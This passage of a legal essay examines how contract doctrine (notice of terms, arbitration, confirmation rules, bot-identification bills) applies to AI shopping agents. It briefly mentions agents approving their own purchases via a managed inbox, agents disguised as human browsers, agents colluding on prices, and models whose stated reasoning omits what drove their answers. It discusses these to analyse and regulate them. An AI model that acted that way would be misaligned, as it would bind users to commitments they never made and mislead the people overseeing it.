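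If the buyer didn't actually know about the terms, courts ask whether a reasonably prudent internet user would have noticed them and whether the buyer then did something that clearly signalled agreement. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares three decisions from 2026 in which the answers depended on details of the screen.

In Tejon v. Zeus Networks, a video service sold subscriptions through two large red buttons. The notice that subscribers agreed to the linked terms was in small grey text below the buttons, crowded in with notes about age limits and renewal. A divided Eleventh Circuit held that the arbitration clause didn't bind the customer. In Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, the Sixth Circuit enforced an arbitration clause. The link was blue and close to the button, the main screen was fairly plain, and someone looking for a mortgage would expect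 a continuing relationship with terms attached. The court still called the question "close" because the print was small.

In *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania reached different results for three users of the same financial app. All three had clicked "Continue" on a 2019 screen that linked to the terms without saying what would count as agreeing, and the court found that this click didn't bind them. Two of them later clicked "I agree" under text that mentioned "a binding arbitration clause and a waiver of class action rights". The court put their claims on hold for arbitration and let the third user's case go ahead. The company has appealed.

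### What is left of the test when software reads the code

An agent that reads the page's code would have no trouble with Zeus's small grey sentence, but the sentence might blur in a screenshot, so whether the page gives good notice could depend on the agent. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports a 2026 ruling that the terms of the chatbot Grok were too faint to bind a user, but faintness hardly matters to software that reads the text directly.

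ArentFox Schiff's *No Assent, No Agreement* describes a November 2025 case against the clothing retailer Maggy London, in which links to the terms appeared beneath the "Pay Now" button. The court accepted that shoppers would notice the links. But the dispute stayed in court because nothing said that paying meant agreeing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Missing Sentence That Can Sink Your Online Terms of Service*. An agent reading the page would not have found that statement either.

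When an agent shops on an ordinary web page, a court should probably still apply the human test, as it should for advertisements. The shop designed the page for people and often can't tell which visitors are software.

That approach doesn't work for an order through a data feed, because there is no page to judge. A court would have to ask whether the feed contained the terms or a link to them, and whether the order message included a way to accept them. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that such systems may produce strong evidence that an order went through but weak evidence that anyone agreed to its terms.

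### Whether the agent's reading gives the user notice

An agent may find and read the terms on a page that fails the human test. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, argues that this is enough to give the user notice. In this view, a bot can't be a legal agent because it can't consent. It is a tool, and its acts count as those of whoever deployed it. If the bot copies a site's terms, its deployer therefore has actual notice of them, even if the bot doesn't understand them, since people don't have to understand terms either.

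On this view, the visibility of the link hardly matters once the bot has copied the terms. Atkinson would also treat a deployer who programs a bot to skip the terms as having notice, because a deployer has to know that terms exist to avoid them. If the bot clicks "accept", the deployer is bound like anyone else. Otherwise, Atkinson says, companies could escape contract law by using software to do what would bind a person.

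Atkinson was writing about companies that copy websites to train AI, and would exempt nonprofits that mainly do scientific research. The argument is strong as applied to these companies because they choose which sites to copy, keep the copied terms on their own machines and can have a lawyer search them.

Atkinson's reasoning fits someone buying a printer through an agent much less well. Atkinson describes the deployer as the entity that controls the bot's capabilities. For a scraper, that is also the company that wants the data. For a shopping agent, the provider controls the capabilities and the user supplies the task, so under Atkinson's description, notice to the agent might count as notice to the provider, not the user.

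The older cases about bots leave room for both views. In *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (2005), Cairo's robots collected details of shop sales from Crossmedia's web pages. The robots couldn't read the terms of use or report that they existed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still held Cairo to a clause requiring lawsuits to take place in Chicago. Cairo admitted that it knew about the terms before it sued, and the court added that Cairo's repeated, automated visits could justify treating it as having known about them even earlier.

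The order is weak authority because the court marked it "not for citation" and made its findings only to decide where the case belonged. *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the court's reasoning for imputing knowledge troubling. Someone who sends an agent to buy one printer is also in a different position from a company whose robots return thousands of times a month.

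Two years later, a federal court in Colorado faced the argument directly. A crawler for the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of websites, had copied a site whose notice set a charge of $5,000 a page. The owner demanded $100,000. The Archive replied that no person there had known of the terms. The court left the point undecided because it wanted more facts. Ottaviani (2007), in *Can A Spider Enter Into A Binding Contract?*, thought that UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, should defeat the Archive's argument that no contract could form, but that the absence of a person might still affect whether the site had presented its terms adequately. That seems right, so the statute doesn't settle the dispute over the printer shop's clause.

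The law firm FBT Gibbons makes the best case for the user. Courts seldom strike down standard terms as unconscionable, partly because the buyer could have reviewed them and chose to go ahead. That reason is weaker when the buyer never saw the page with the terms. The firm still expects courts to be reluctant to strike them down, since terms don't become more one-sided when software accepts them.

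The shop can reply that the user chose to be absent. Cripps' *Artificial Acceptance*, a British law firm's analysis, argues that the user is bound by terms the software accepts, as part of the risk of using it. The law treats human helpers similarly. *How Powerful Is One Click of a Mouse?* (Murphy, 2026) describes a California case in which an officer of a campaign group bought snacks and tools on Walmart's site. The court accepted that his clicks might have created an arbitration agreement between Walmart and the group, but they couldn't bind the state of California, on whose behalf the group was suing, because he hadn't been shopping for the state.

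Agency law generally treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal, partly because the agent has a duty to report it. A tool has no such duty and, in the ordinary sense, no knowledge. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce* explains that in the Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades, the exchange had to argue that the trading software was more than a tool so that the software's knowledge could count as the user's. So treating an AI agent as a tool is the easiest way to make its click the user's act, but it makes it harder to say that the user knew what the agent read.

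### The arbitration clause in the printer purchase

The result depends first on what the shop displayed. If the checkout had a box beside the words "I agree to the terms, including binding arbitration", and the agent ticked it, the clause probably binds an American user. It would bind a person who ticked the box without reading, and the law attributes the agent's tick to the user. The user's remaining argument is that the clause is unconscionable. In the EU, the directive on unfair contract terms lists clauses that force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration as potentially unfair, so the clause might fail no matter who ticked the box.

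If the shop had only a link at the bottom of the page, the clause probably wouldn't bind a human shopper. If the agent's log shows that it opened the link, Atkinson's reasoning would bind the user, but only because the agent was thorough. A user whose agent never noticed the link would not be bound. Providers would then have a reason to build agents that don't read terms, which would be bad for consumers, and the shop would benefit from a design that fails to bind people.

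This oddity already exists for human shoppers, since someone who opens the link and reads the clause loses the protection that a careless shopper keeps. But the person who read the clause could decide whether to go ahead, so I expect a sensible court to ask whether the information reached someone who could act on it. The shop's poor design no longer matters much if the agent told the user about the clause and the user said "buy it". If the agent didn't mention the clause, the shop shouldn't benefit from the agent having read it, because the shop never properly warned the user.

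The most troublesome case is a partial summary. The agent reads the terms and tells the user, "Printer, $180, free delivery, returns within 30 days. Standard terms apply. Shall I buy it?" The user agrees.

If the shop displayed the clause properly, the omission probably doesn't help the user against the shop, which never saw the summary and couldn't correct it. The user's complaint is against the provider, though losing the right to go to court over $60 is hard to value. If the shop's page was defective, the summary doesn't fix the defect. People ask for summaries to avoid reading the full terms, and a summary that mentions returns suggests that it has covered what matters. This weakens the argument the shop might make that "standard terms apply" would have led a prudent person to ask for the rest.

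Some researchers already treat silent acceptance as a failure by the agent. One group of tests in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) has agents handle leases, employment agreements and similar documents. The agent fails if it signs without reviewing the terms, or without warning the user about terms nobody has read. This standard is useful for a lease but may be too strict for buying a printer, since users would ignore constant warnings just as they would constant confirmation requests.

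Keeping the printer could also affect whether the user is bound. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and mistakenly accepts a clause making the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay. The company may have ratified the clause by doing so, even though none of the staff saw it, and its ignorance may look deliberate. A household that unpacks one printer has a much stronger argument that it did not ratify the clause, unless the confirmation email set the clause out.

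### If everyone can have the fine print read

Until recently, reading the terms took more effort than it was worth. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher consider what happens when language models, which they call "smart readers", make it nearly effortless. These models can simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the person, interpret particular terms and rank the contract against others. Even modest use might help everyone, because shops could compete on terms once an informed minority noticed them.

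This would help the printer buyer, because an agent could report that one shop demands arbitration and another selling the same printer for $183 doesn't. But if every shop demands arbitration, the user would learn from a perfect summary only what they will have to accept. Agents that refuse objectionable terms, as Pasquale and Carter propose for privacy, would help only if enough of them refused that shops lost money.

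The summaries are also imperfect. In a later test, language models cut the length of contracts by 49 percent and made them easier to read, according to Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*. But Arbel acknowledges in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* that the models sometimes misstated legal terms. Models have improved greatly since then, so the error rate is probably out of date. The kind of error still matters, because a model that regularly omits arbitration clauses from its summaries does so for all its users.

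Shops can test contract wording on popular models, so a drafter could reword a clause until the models' summaries stopped mentioning it. The drafter could do this without hidden text or false statements, so it would be hard to prove without the shop's drafts. A court could still compare the clause with agents' summaries of it. If competent agents usually miss the clause but find similar ones elsewhere, that is some evidence that the wording is unclear, perhaps deliberately.

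A shop that recognises agents could easily send them mild terms and keep the arbitration clause for everyone else, leaving buyers without such tools with the worse terms that Arbel feared. Even an accurate summary could harm people. A European buyer who learns that the terms require arbitration may give up on a claim, although a court might never enforce the clause. A good agent should say which terms may be unenforceable as well as what they say.

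There is a risk that judges will relax consumer protection too early. Much of it rests on the premise that nobody reads standard terms. If agents read them, a shop can argue that buyers no longer need protection from unfair terms. That argument would be incomplete even if everyone had a perfect agent, because a buyer can know that a term is unfair and still have no alternative.

### What the terms mean when nobody understood them

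Even terms that bind both sides can be unclear. Say the ink plan is "free for 30 days", and the user leaves the printer in its box for three weeks. The shop counts from the order date and charges $12 on day 31. The user thinks the free period started when they first switched on the printer.

Courts mostly ask what a reasonable person would take the words to mean. When the words have two reasonable meanings, some judges consider what the parties understood at the time. Here only the shop's lawyers had an understanding, though the user's agent may have written "free month starts at setup" in its log.

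Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* separates what the agent did from why it did it, both of which such a log might show. Developers can reliably record the instruction the agent received, the tools it used and what it agreed to. Its reasons are much harder to establish. Hoffman cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which planted hints changed the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model's stated reasoning acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because it composes a new explanation each time.

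The log entry is good evidence that the agent generated those words before ordering, but poor evidence that this reading caused the purchase. It isn't evidence of anything the user thought unless the agent passed that reading on. A court doesn't need the entry in this case because it can apply the old rule of interpreting an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and the user keeps the $12.

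That rule gives no answer when two agents negotiate a deal and neither side wrote the terms. Hoffman compares this with Raffles v. Wichelhaus, an 1864 English case about cotton due to arrive on a ship called Peerless, where each party meant a different ship of that name. Judges can usually resolve such ambiguities by looking at trade customs or the parties' past dealings, but two agents closing their first deal may have neither.

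The law professor James Toomey, whose article on "zombie" contracts Hoffman discusses, goes further. He argues that a language model's output may mean nothing, like clouds that happen to spell out a sentence, because nobody intends to communicate through it. On this account, courts look at outward signs of agreement because they are good evidence of what people really agreed to, so the signs are not evidence of anything when no people agreed.

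Hoffman accepts much of the theory but thinks it is built around an unrealistic case. In real disputes, people have authorised the agents, shipped goods and relied on the deal, even though they never considered the particular term. A supplier that has delivered 1,000 printers needs to know who pays for the damaged ones, so it isn't useful to answer that the words meant nothing.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) tests another source of evidence, the rest of the contract. The researchers took real contracts, removed a term the parties had negotiated, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked people and language models to predict the missing term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent. The models' predictions also changed when the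 researchers changed other parts of a contract, so the models weren't just repeating common practice.

Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about such deals and one third to the language of the particular contract. Where the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time, though that was still better than every group of people. The terms the models recovered were ones the parties had written. Arbel and Hoffman think the results probably also hold for many terms that parties never wrote, but the experiment can't test that directly.

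The method suits a negotiated supply contract better than the printer shop's terms. Nobody bargained over the shop's terms, so a model asked to fill a gap in them would largely predict what shops usually write, which is usually what suits shops. Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat predictions as evidence that either side can contest. They also suggest that parties could name a model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause, though in a consumer contract the shop would choose the model.

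### The records each side should keep

In a dispute, the parties may disagree about whether the contract is the published terms, the changes the agents negotiated, the agents' logs or the platform's settings. FBT Gibbons expects the side least able to reconstruct the deal to bear more of the loss.

The shop should keep the exact terms in force at the moment of the order, with a timestamped copy of the checkout as it appeared on phones and computers. A general statement about what the website usually says isn't enough. If the shop sells through a feed, it should keep the message it sent, the reply that accepted the terms, and anything showing whether the buyer was software. The click log should record which version of the terms each acceptance applies to.

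The provider should keep the page or feed as the agent received it, the model version, the summary exactly as the user saw it, and a log that separates what the user asked for, what the software inferred, what the shop presented and what the agent accepted. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a versioned record of the terms an agent accepted, with the agent's assessment of each clause. That would show whether the agent ever found the arbitration clause. Because of the problem Hoffman describes, a judge should treat the assessment as something the agent generated at the time, not as proof of why it clicked.

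Users hold the fewest records and are harmed most if the provider deletes its log. They should save the instruction, any approval they gave, the summary and the order confirmation. They also need access to the provider's records, ideally under a contract or law that sets how long the provider must keep them.

Some companies may prefer to keep the logs out of court. Hoffman has drafted a clause that makes the final order conclusive and bars agents' reasoning as evidence of what a term means. It makes exceptions for fraud, disputes over whether the record is genuine or the agent had authority, and defences that people can't waive. Two companies with lawyers might sensibly agree to that. In the printer shop's terms, the clause could exclude the user's best evidence, and the agent would probably accept it along with the other terms.

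## Choosing how to adapt a rule

Buying one printer can involve a dozen rules that assume a human reader, and an adaptation that suits one rule may be wrong for another. A court can sensibly treat an AI agent's click as the user's order for the printer but refuse to treat the same agent's click as consent to advertising cookies. The two rules have different purposes, so a judge or legislator should settle what a rule is for before deciding how to adapt it to AI agents.

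### A procedure in five steps

1. Identify what someone has to perceive, and who that is. It may be one fact, such as a price, or a whole document. Check whether the rule requires actual perception, a fair opportunity to perceive, or only an imagined reader. Unless it requires actual perception, it can often cover a purchase by an agent without any change.
2. State the purpose. A rule about reading or agreeing may exist to give people facts, to make them pause before a commitment, to create proof, or to leave a decision with the person it affects. If the purpose is unclear, look at the complaints that led legislators to write the rule.
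3. Ask whether the agent's reading serves that purpose. Software can compare prices and keep records better than most people can. But it informs the user only if it passes the facts on, and an agent that reads a warning doesn't make its user pause.
4. Decide who can best prevent an error. Compare what the shop, the provider and the user each know, what each could change, and what the change would cost. A shop that could have avoided the mistake with a ten-word question should normally bear the loss.
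5. Choose the mildest response that serves the purpose, and check that the court or legislature has the power to adopt it.

Under this procedure, a judge can rely on a rule's purpose only where the text allows more than one reading. If a statute plainly requires a person to sign, the judge has to apply it even where an agent would do just as well.

Courts also have fewer options than legislatures. A judge can attribute an agent's reading to its user but can't set up a register of agents, just as the Supreme Court couldn't set a royalty of two cents per piano roll in 1908.

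### Five responses compared

| Response | Strongest case for | Strongest case against | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's reading as the user's | Sellers can rely on orders, and users can't avoid inconvenient knowledge by sending software | Users answer for facts that nobody told them | Ordinary terms of a purchase the user asked for |
| Require a person to confirm certain acts | It puts the decision in front of the person it affects | People approve without looking, and the approval then counts against them | Rare, lasting commitments |
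| Require agents to identify themselves | Sites, advertisers and courts can tell which visits were software and who runs it | Sites can use the information to block agents or charge their users more | Site access, advertising counts, tracing a faulty agent |
| Require machine-readable terms and signals | Agents receive exact facts and can pass on exact refusals | The facts may stop at the agent, and people without a good agent gain little | Prices, contract lengths, refusals of tracking |
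| Leave the matter to private agreement | The parties can divide the risk to suit their business, without waiting for legislation | In a consumer sale the shop writes the terms and the agent accepts them | Repeated dealings between companies |

A legislature can combine these responses, and some work badly alone.

### Requiring a person to confirm

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation, published model rules in May 2025 on "digital assistants", its term for consumers' AI agents. Article 6 would require a provider to build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Under a confirmation model the agent waits for the user's approval, while under an objection model it goes ahead unless the user says no.

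If the user ignores the message, the ink plan never starts under a rule requiring confirmation, but under a rule allowing objection it starts and the user pays $12 a month, even though the provider has complied with Article 6. Article 22 might still help this user, because it limits attribution when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this limit would be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Her concern is strongest where the trader had no way to notice the mistake. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

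Confirmation also fails when people approve without looking. Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, who designed the protocol in *Anumati*, once built a system that required a technology company's users to accept each new version of its terms before continuing. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, enough to read at most about 16 words at four words a second. The system could prove which version each person had accepted, but not whether anyone had understood it. This figure comes from one company, and people trying to log in probably pay less attention than people about to spend money.

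A careless approval can leave the user worse off than no approval, because it gives the shop evidence that the user personally agreed to the plan. Without that approval, the user can argue that the agent went beyond its instructions.

People are more likely to approve requests carelessly when they get them often. A request may also repeat the agent's own mistake, such as describing the plan as "free ink". And if the shop emails a confirmation link to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent can approve its own purchase.

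A regulator could test whether a confirmation screen works by asking a sample of buyers the next day whether they had agreed to any future payments, and for how much. If most don't know, the shop is getting evidence of consent from a screen that doesn't inform most buyers.

Confirmation rules are also appearing outside shopping. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and would require a person to "corroborate" the result if the employer relied primarily on such a system. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Rubber-stamping is a greater danger here than in shopping, because a manager who approves a dismissal without checking it doesn't lose their own job.

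### Requiring agents to identify themselves

The Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, a New York bill, passed the state legislature on June 5, 2026, but the governor had not signed it by October 13, as Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) report in *Web Scraping Digest*. It expressly covers AI agents but protects only news sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York, including sources based elsewhere. Visiting software would have to name itself and the company behind it in its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser or bot to a server. It would also have to disclose every possible use of the content.

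The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, but only where the undisclosed software burdened the site or caused economic harm. An agent that reads one printer review doesn't burden the site, though a magazine might call the lost ad view economic harm. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill gives no guidance on assessing harm or counting violations, and that the required details may not fit in a user-agent string.

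The federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a House bill still in committee in September, would cover every kind of website. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, explains that it contains two bans. The first prohibits undisclosed bots whose access is likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. The second prohibits intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not this causes harm. A provider whose agent deliberately poses as an ordinary Chrome user could therefore violate the second ban even if the agent pays for everything it orders.

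The bill's main sponsor, Representative Laurel Lee, argues that people who run websites are "too often left in the dark" about who is visiting them (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*, 2026). But some useful software has to go unnoticed. Brown gives the example of researchers who send automated requests to find out whether a company shows different people different prices. If every request identified the study, the company could change its behaviour. EFF and other civil society groups asked New York's governor to reject the state bill on the grounds that it would harm free expression (Alajaji and Noble, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*, 2026).

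A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can refuse it. A duty to identify agents therefore gives shops more power over shoppers who use agents, unless the law also gives agents some right to enter.

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from Senator Warner's office combines the two. Users could appoint a registered agent to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million American customers, on the same terms they would have themselves. The agent's provider would register with the FTC, and platforms could turn away unregistered agents. A platform could charge reasonable fees for heavy use, which the provider could ask the FTC to review. Amazon would presumably have to admit a registered agent that met its security standards, but a small printer shop could still refuse it.

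The draft also forbids an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Agents would have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, and terms of service couldn't waive these duties. The duties don't include getting the user's approval for each purchase, though the FTC could set special terms for particular commercial settings.

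Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* objects that the scheme's prerequisites don't exist yet, including legal duties of loyalty, agents that understand a particular consumer's interests, and agent behaviour that consumers can follow. The Act itself would create the duties, but no statute can supply the other two by itself, so the objection is stronger on those.

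Legislators also have to decide what an agent should disclose. Bandara and colleagues propose that every request carry the agent's identity, the person it represents and its intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person. When an agent is shopping, naming its provider would usually be enough until it places an order. Giving the user's name to every page the agent opens would let sites build the sort of profile that cookie rules try to prevent.

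The European Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of digital consumer law, made a similar pairing. According to the law firm Freshfields, its suggestions include a right to use digital assistants, a duty to inform about their use, and protection against "forced" automated contracting, so that shops couldn't make consumers deal through software.

### Recording what an agent accepted

Terms written for software are effective only if agents obey them. *Anumati* cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents in which only six had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and 16 had no clear statement.

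Its protocol is designed for agents that deal with other agents or with software tools, and it uses three kinds of record. The business publishes its terms as a list of separate claims, with a version number and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the text. The visiting agent records whether it understood and accepts each claim, and it can't skip any. Before each later action, the agent records which claim it checked, whether the action may go ahead, and why.

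The most useful feature for a buyer is partial acceptance, which lets the agent accept some claims and dispute others. The business must then block only what depends on the disputed claims. For example, an agent buying a printer could accept the terms of sale but dispute the monthly charge for an ink plan, and a shop that had adopted the protocol would have to sell the printer without the plan.

In a demonstration with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one agent refused to combine data to profile people's behaviour, which the policy prohibited, but went ahead with a statistical analysis. The test used one policy with three prohibitions, so it shows that the protocol's parts work together but gives little evidence of how it would handle a shop's full terms. A language model may also interpret the same claim differently on two runs, and the business can't check whether the agent correctly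 reports its model and settings.

The business keeps the authoritative copy of the records. The protocol recommends that the agent's side also keep a copy, and a legislator who adopted the idea for consumers should make that compulsory. Even a complete record could show that the agent examined and accepted the $12 charge without showing that the user ever heard of it.

### Leaving it to the parties

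Companies that deal with each other regularly can agree in advance on what their agents may do. ELI and UNCITRAL are drafting optional terms for this purpose, based on UNCITRAL's Model Law. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents version 7, dated May 28, 2026, which ELI's governing bodies have not approved. Under the terms, the companies would choose which automated systems are eligible and promise not to challenge a contract solely because no person supervised it. Each company would bear the legal effects of its own system's actions, with exceptions for an "unexpected outcome".

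The draft offers three definitions of that phrase, and the choice among them can decide a case. Suppose a company sets its agent to order at most 50 printers, but its contract with a wholesaler lets agents order up to 1,000, and the agent orders 500. The order was expected under the definition based on the contract's limits, but unexpected under the one based on the user's own settings. Under the definition based on reasonable expectations, the answer might depend on whether the company had ever ordered more than 40. The wholesaler can see the contract's limit but not the company's settings, so it would be wise to insist on the contractual definition.

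The parties also choose what follows from an unexpected outcome. They can agree that:

- the company is not bound, with no duty to give notice;
- the company may object promptly, after which both sides review the order and may agree to drop it;
- the company may keep or reject the order, with prompt notice either way;
- the company is bound unless it promptly rejects the order.

If the company can freely keep or reject the order, it can keep the extra printers only if the wholesale price rises, which is the same kind of speculation that a freely cancellable flight allows. The draft requires "prompt" notice without defining it, so the parties should set a deadline in hours.

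ELI's project is due to run until March 2027 and to cover consumer contracts as well, which will be harder. A promise not to object to the lack of human supervision is a fair exchange between two companies with lawyers, but in the printer shop's terms it would be another unread clause that the agent accepts.

Agents could also negotiate copyright licences. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) considers how agents for creators and users could agree on access, credit and payment. It reports about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, and the best-known involve large publishers. A freelance reviewer can't afford to negotiate over a single reading worth two cents, but the reviewer's agent could do so thousands of times a day.

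Jurcys and Fenwick expect such markets to fail in new ways, through miscoordination, conflict and collusion among agents. For example, the agents of ten printer reviewers might all settle on a price of ten cents when competition would have produced two, even though no reviewer asked them to. Jurcys and Fenwick propose three layers of supervision: legal rules, technical controls, and oversight of the market as a whole. They also expect critics to object that any one work adds little value. That objection is weaker for retrieval than for training, because a log can record which review an answer used. But an agent needs a licence only if the law restricts what it does, so a reviewer's agent has little to sell if other agents may lawfully read an open review and report that the printer rarely jams.

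### Working through a rule on recurring charges

Suppose a legislature is considering this rule: "A seller may not collect a recurring charge unless the buyer has confirmed it in person." It resembles Article 20 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, but it would apply even without a free trial.

This is an actual-perception rule, because the buyer has to take in that the ink plan costs $12 a month from day 31 until they cancel it. "In person" could mean standing at a counter, but legislators writing for online sales almost certainly mean that the buyer answers personally, so they should write "personally".

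The rule exists to stop people from paying month after month for something they never decided to buy. Proof of the order is at most a secondary purpose, since the shop already has records. The agent's reading serves that secondary purpose well, and if the agent reports the charge, the person learns of it too. But the agent's reading doesn't mean the person decided to subscribe.

A standing instruction, such as one to accept subscriptions under $15 a month, would supply that decision. A judge applying the quoted words would probably still require confirmation, because the buyer must have confirmed "it", meaning the particular charge. A legislature could allow standing permissions that specify a product type and maximum price and expire after a year.

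The shop can prevent the error most easily, by not charging until its request is answered. But it can't tell whether the user or the agent answered, so the agent's provider has to deliver the request to the user and stop the agent from answering it. The user should be able to recover the money from the shop, and the shop should be able to recover it from the provider if the agent answered in the user's place.

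Requiring the user to confirm personally fits the rule's purpose better than the alternatives. If the agent's acceptance counted as the user's, the rule would have no effect. A compulsory data field for recurring charges would help the agent notice the plan, but no person would have chosen the plan. Leaving the matter to private agreement would let the shop waive the protection in its own terms. The rule does need a limited duty to identify the provider, because a shop can't claim against a provider it can't name.

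The rule takes little of buyers' time if it stays narrow. If 1,000 buyers each spend ten seconds on the confirmation request, they spend less than three hours in total. Suppose 700 of them don't want the plan and would otherwise each pay $12 before cancelling. The rule saves them $8,400 if everyone reads the request, and $2,100 if only one in four does. Requiring confirmation for more kinds of purchase is likely to lower the share of buyers who read the requests, so legislators should avoid adding one-off purchases to the rule.

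The final text might read: "A seller may not collect any payment that falls due after the purchase unless the buyer has personally accepted it, after receiving one short message that states the amount, the date of the first payment and how to cancel. If the buyer does not reply, the payment is refused and the rest of the sale is unaffected." This covers a single deferred payment as well as a monthly one, though it would need an exception for ordinary instalments on the printer itself. A price increase would need a new acceptance. If the shop instead charged $144 for a year of ink at checkout, the rule wouldn't apply, but the total of $324 would exceed the user's limit, so a competent agent should refuse.

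A rule that requires the user to answer "personally" should accept a spoken yes as well as one given on a screen, as long as it is the user's own. A blind user may rely on the same agent to read messages aloud and pass on the answer. The provider would need to keep a record of that answer, separate from anything the agent generated.

After a year, the regulator should compare how many buyers cancel at the first charge with how many did before the rule. If 700 of every 1,000 still cancel, buyers are approving without looking, and the legislature should consider making every such plan end automatically after a few months.
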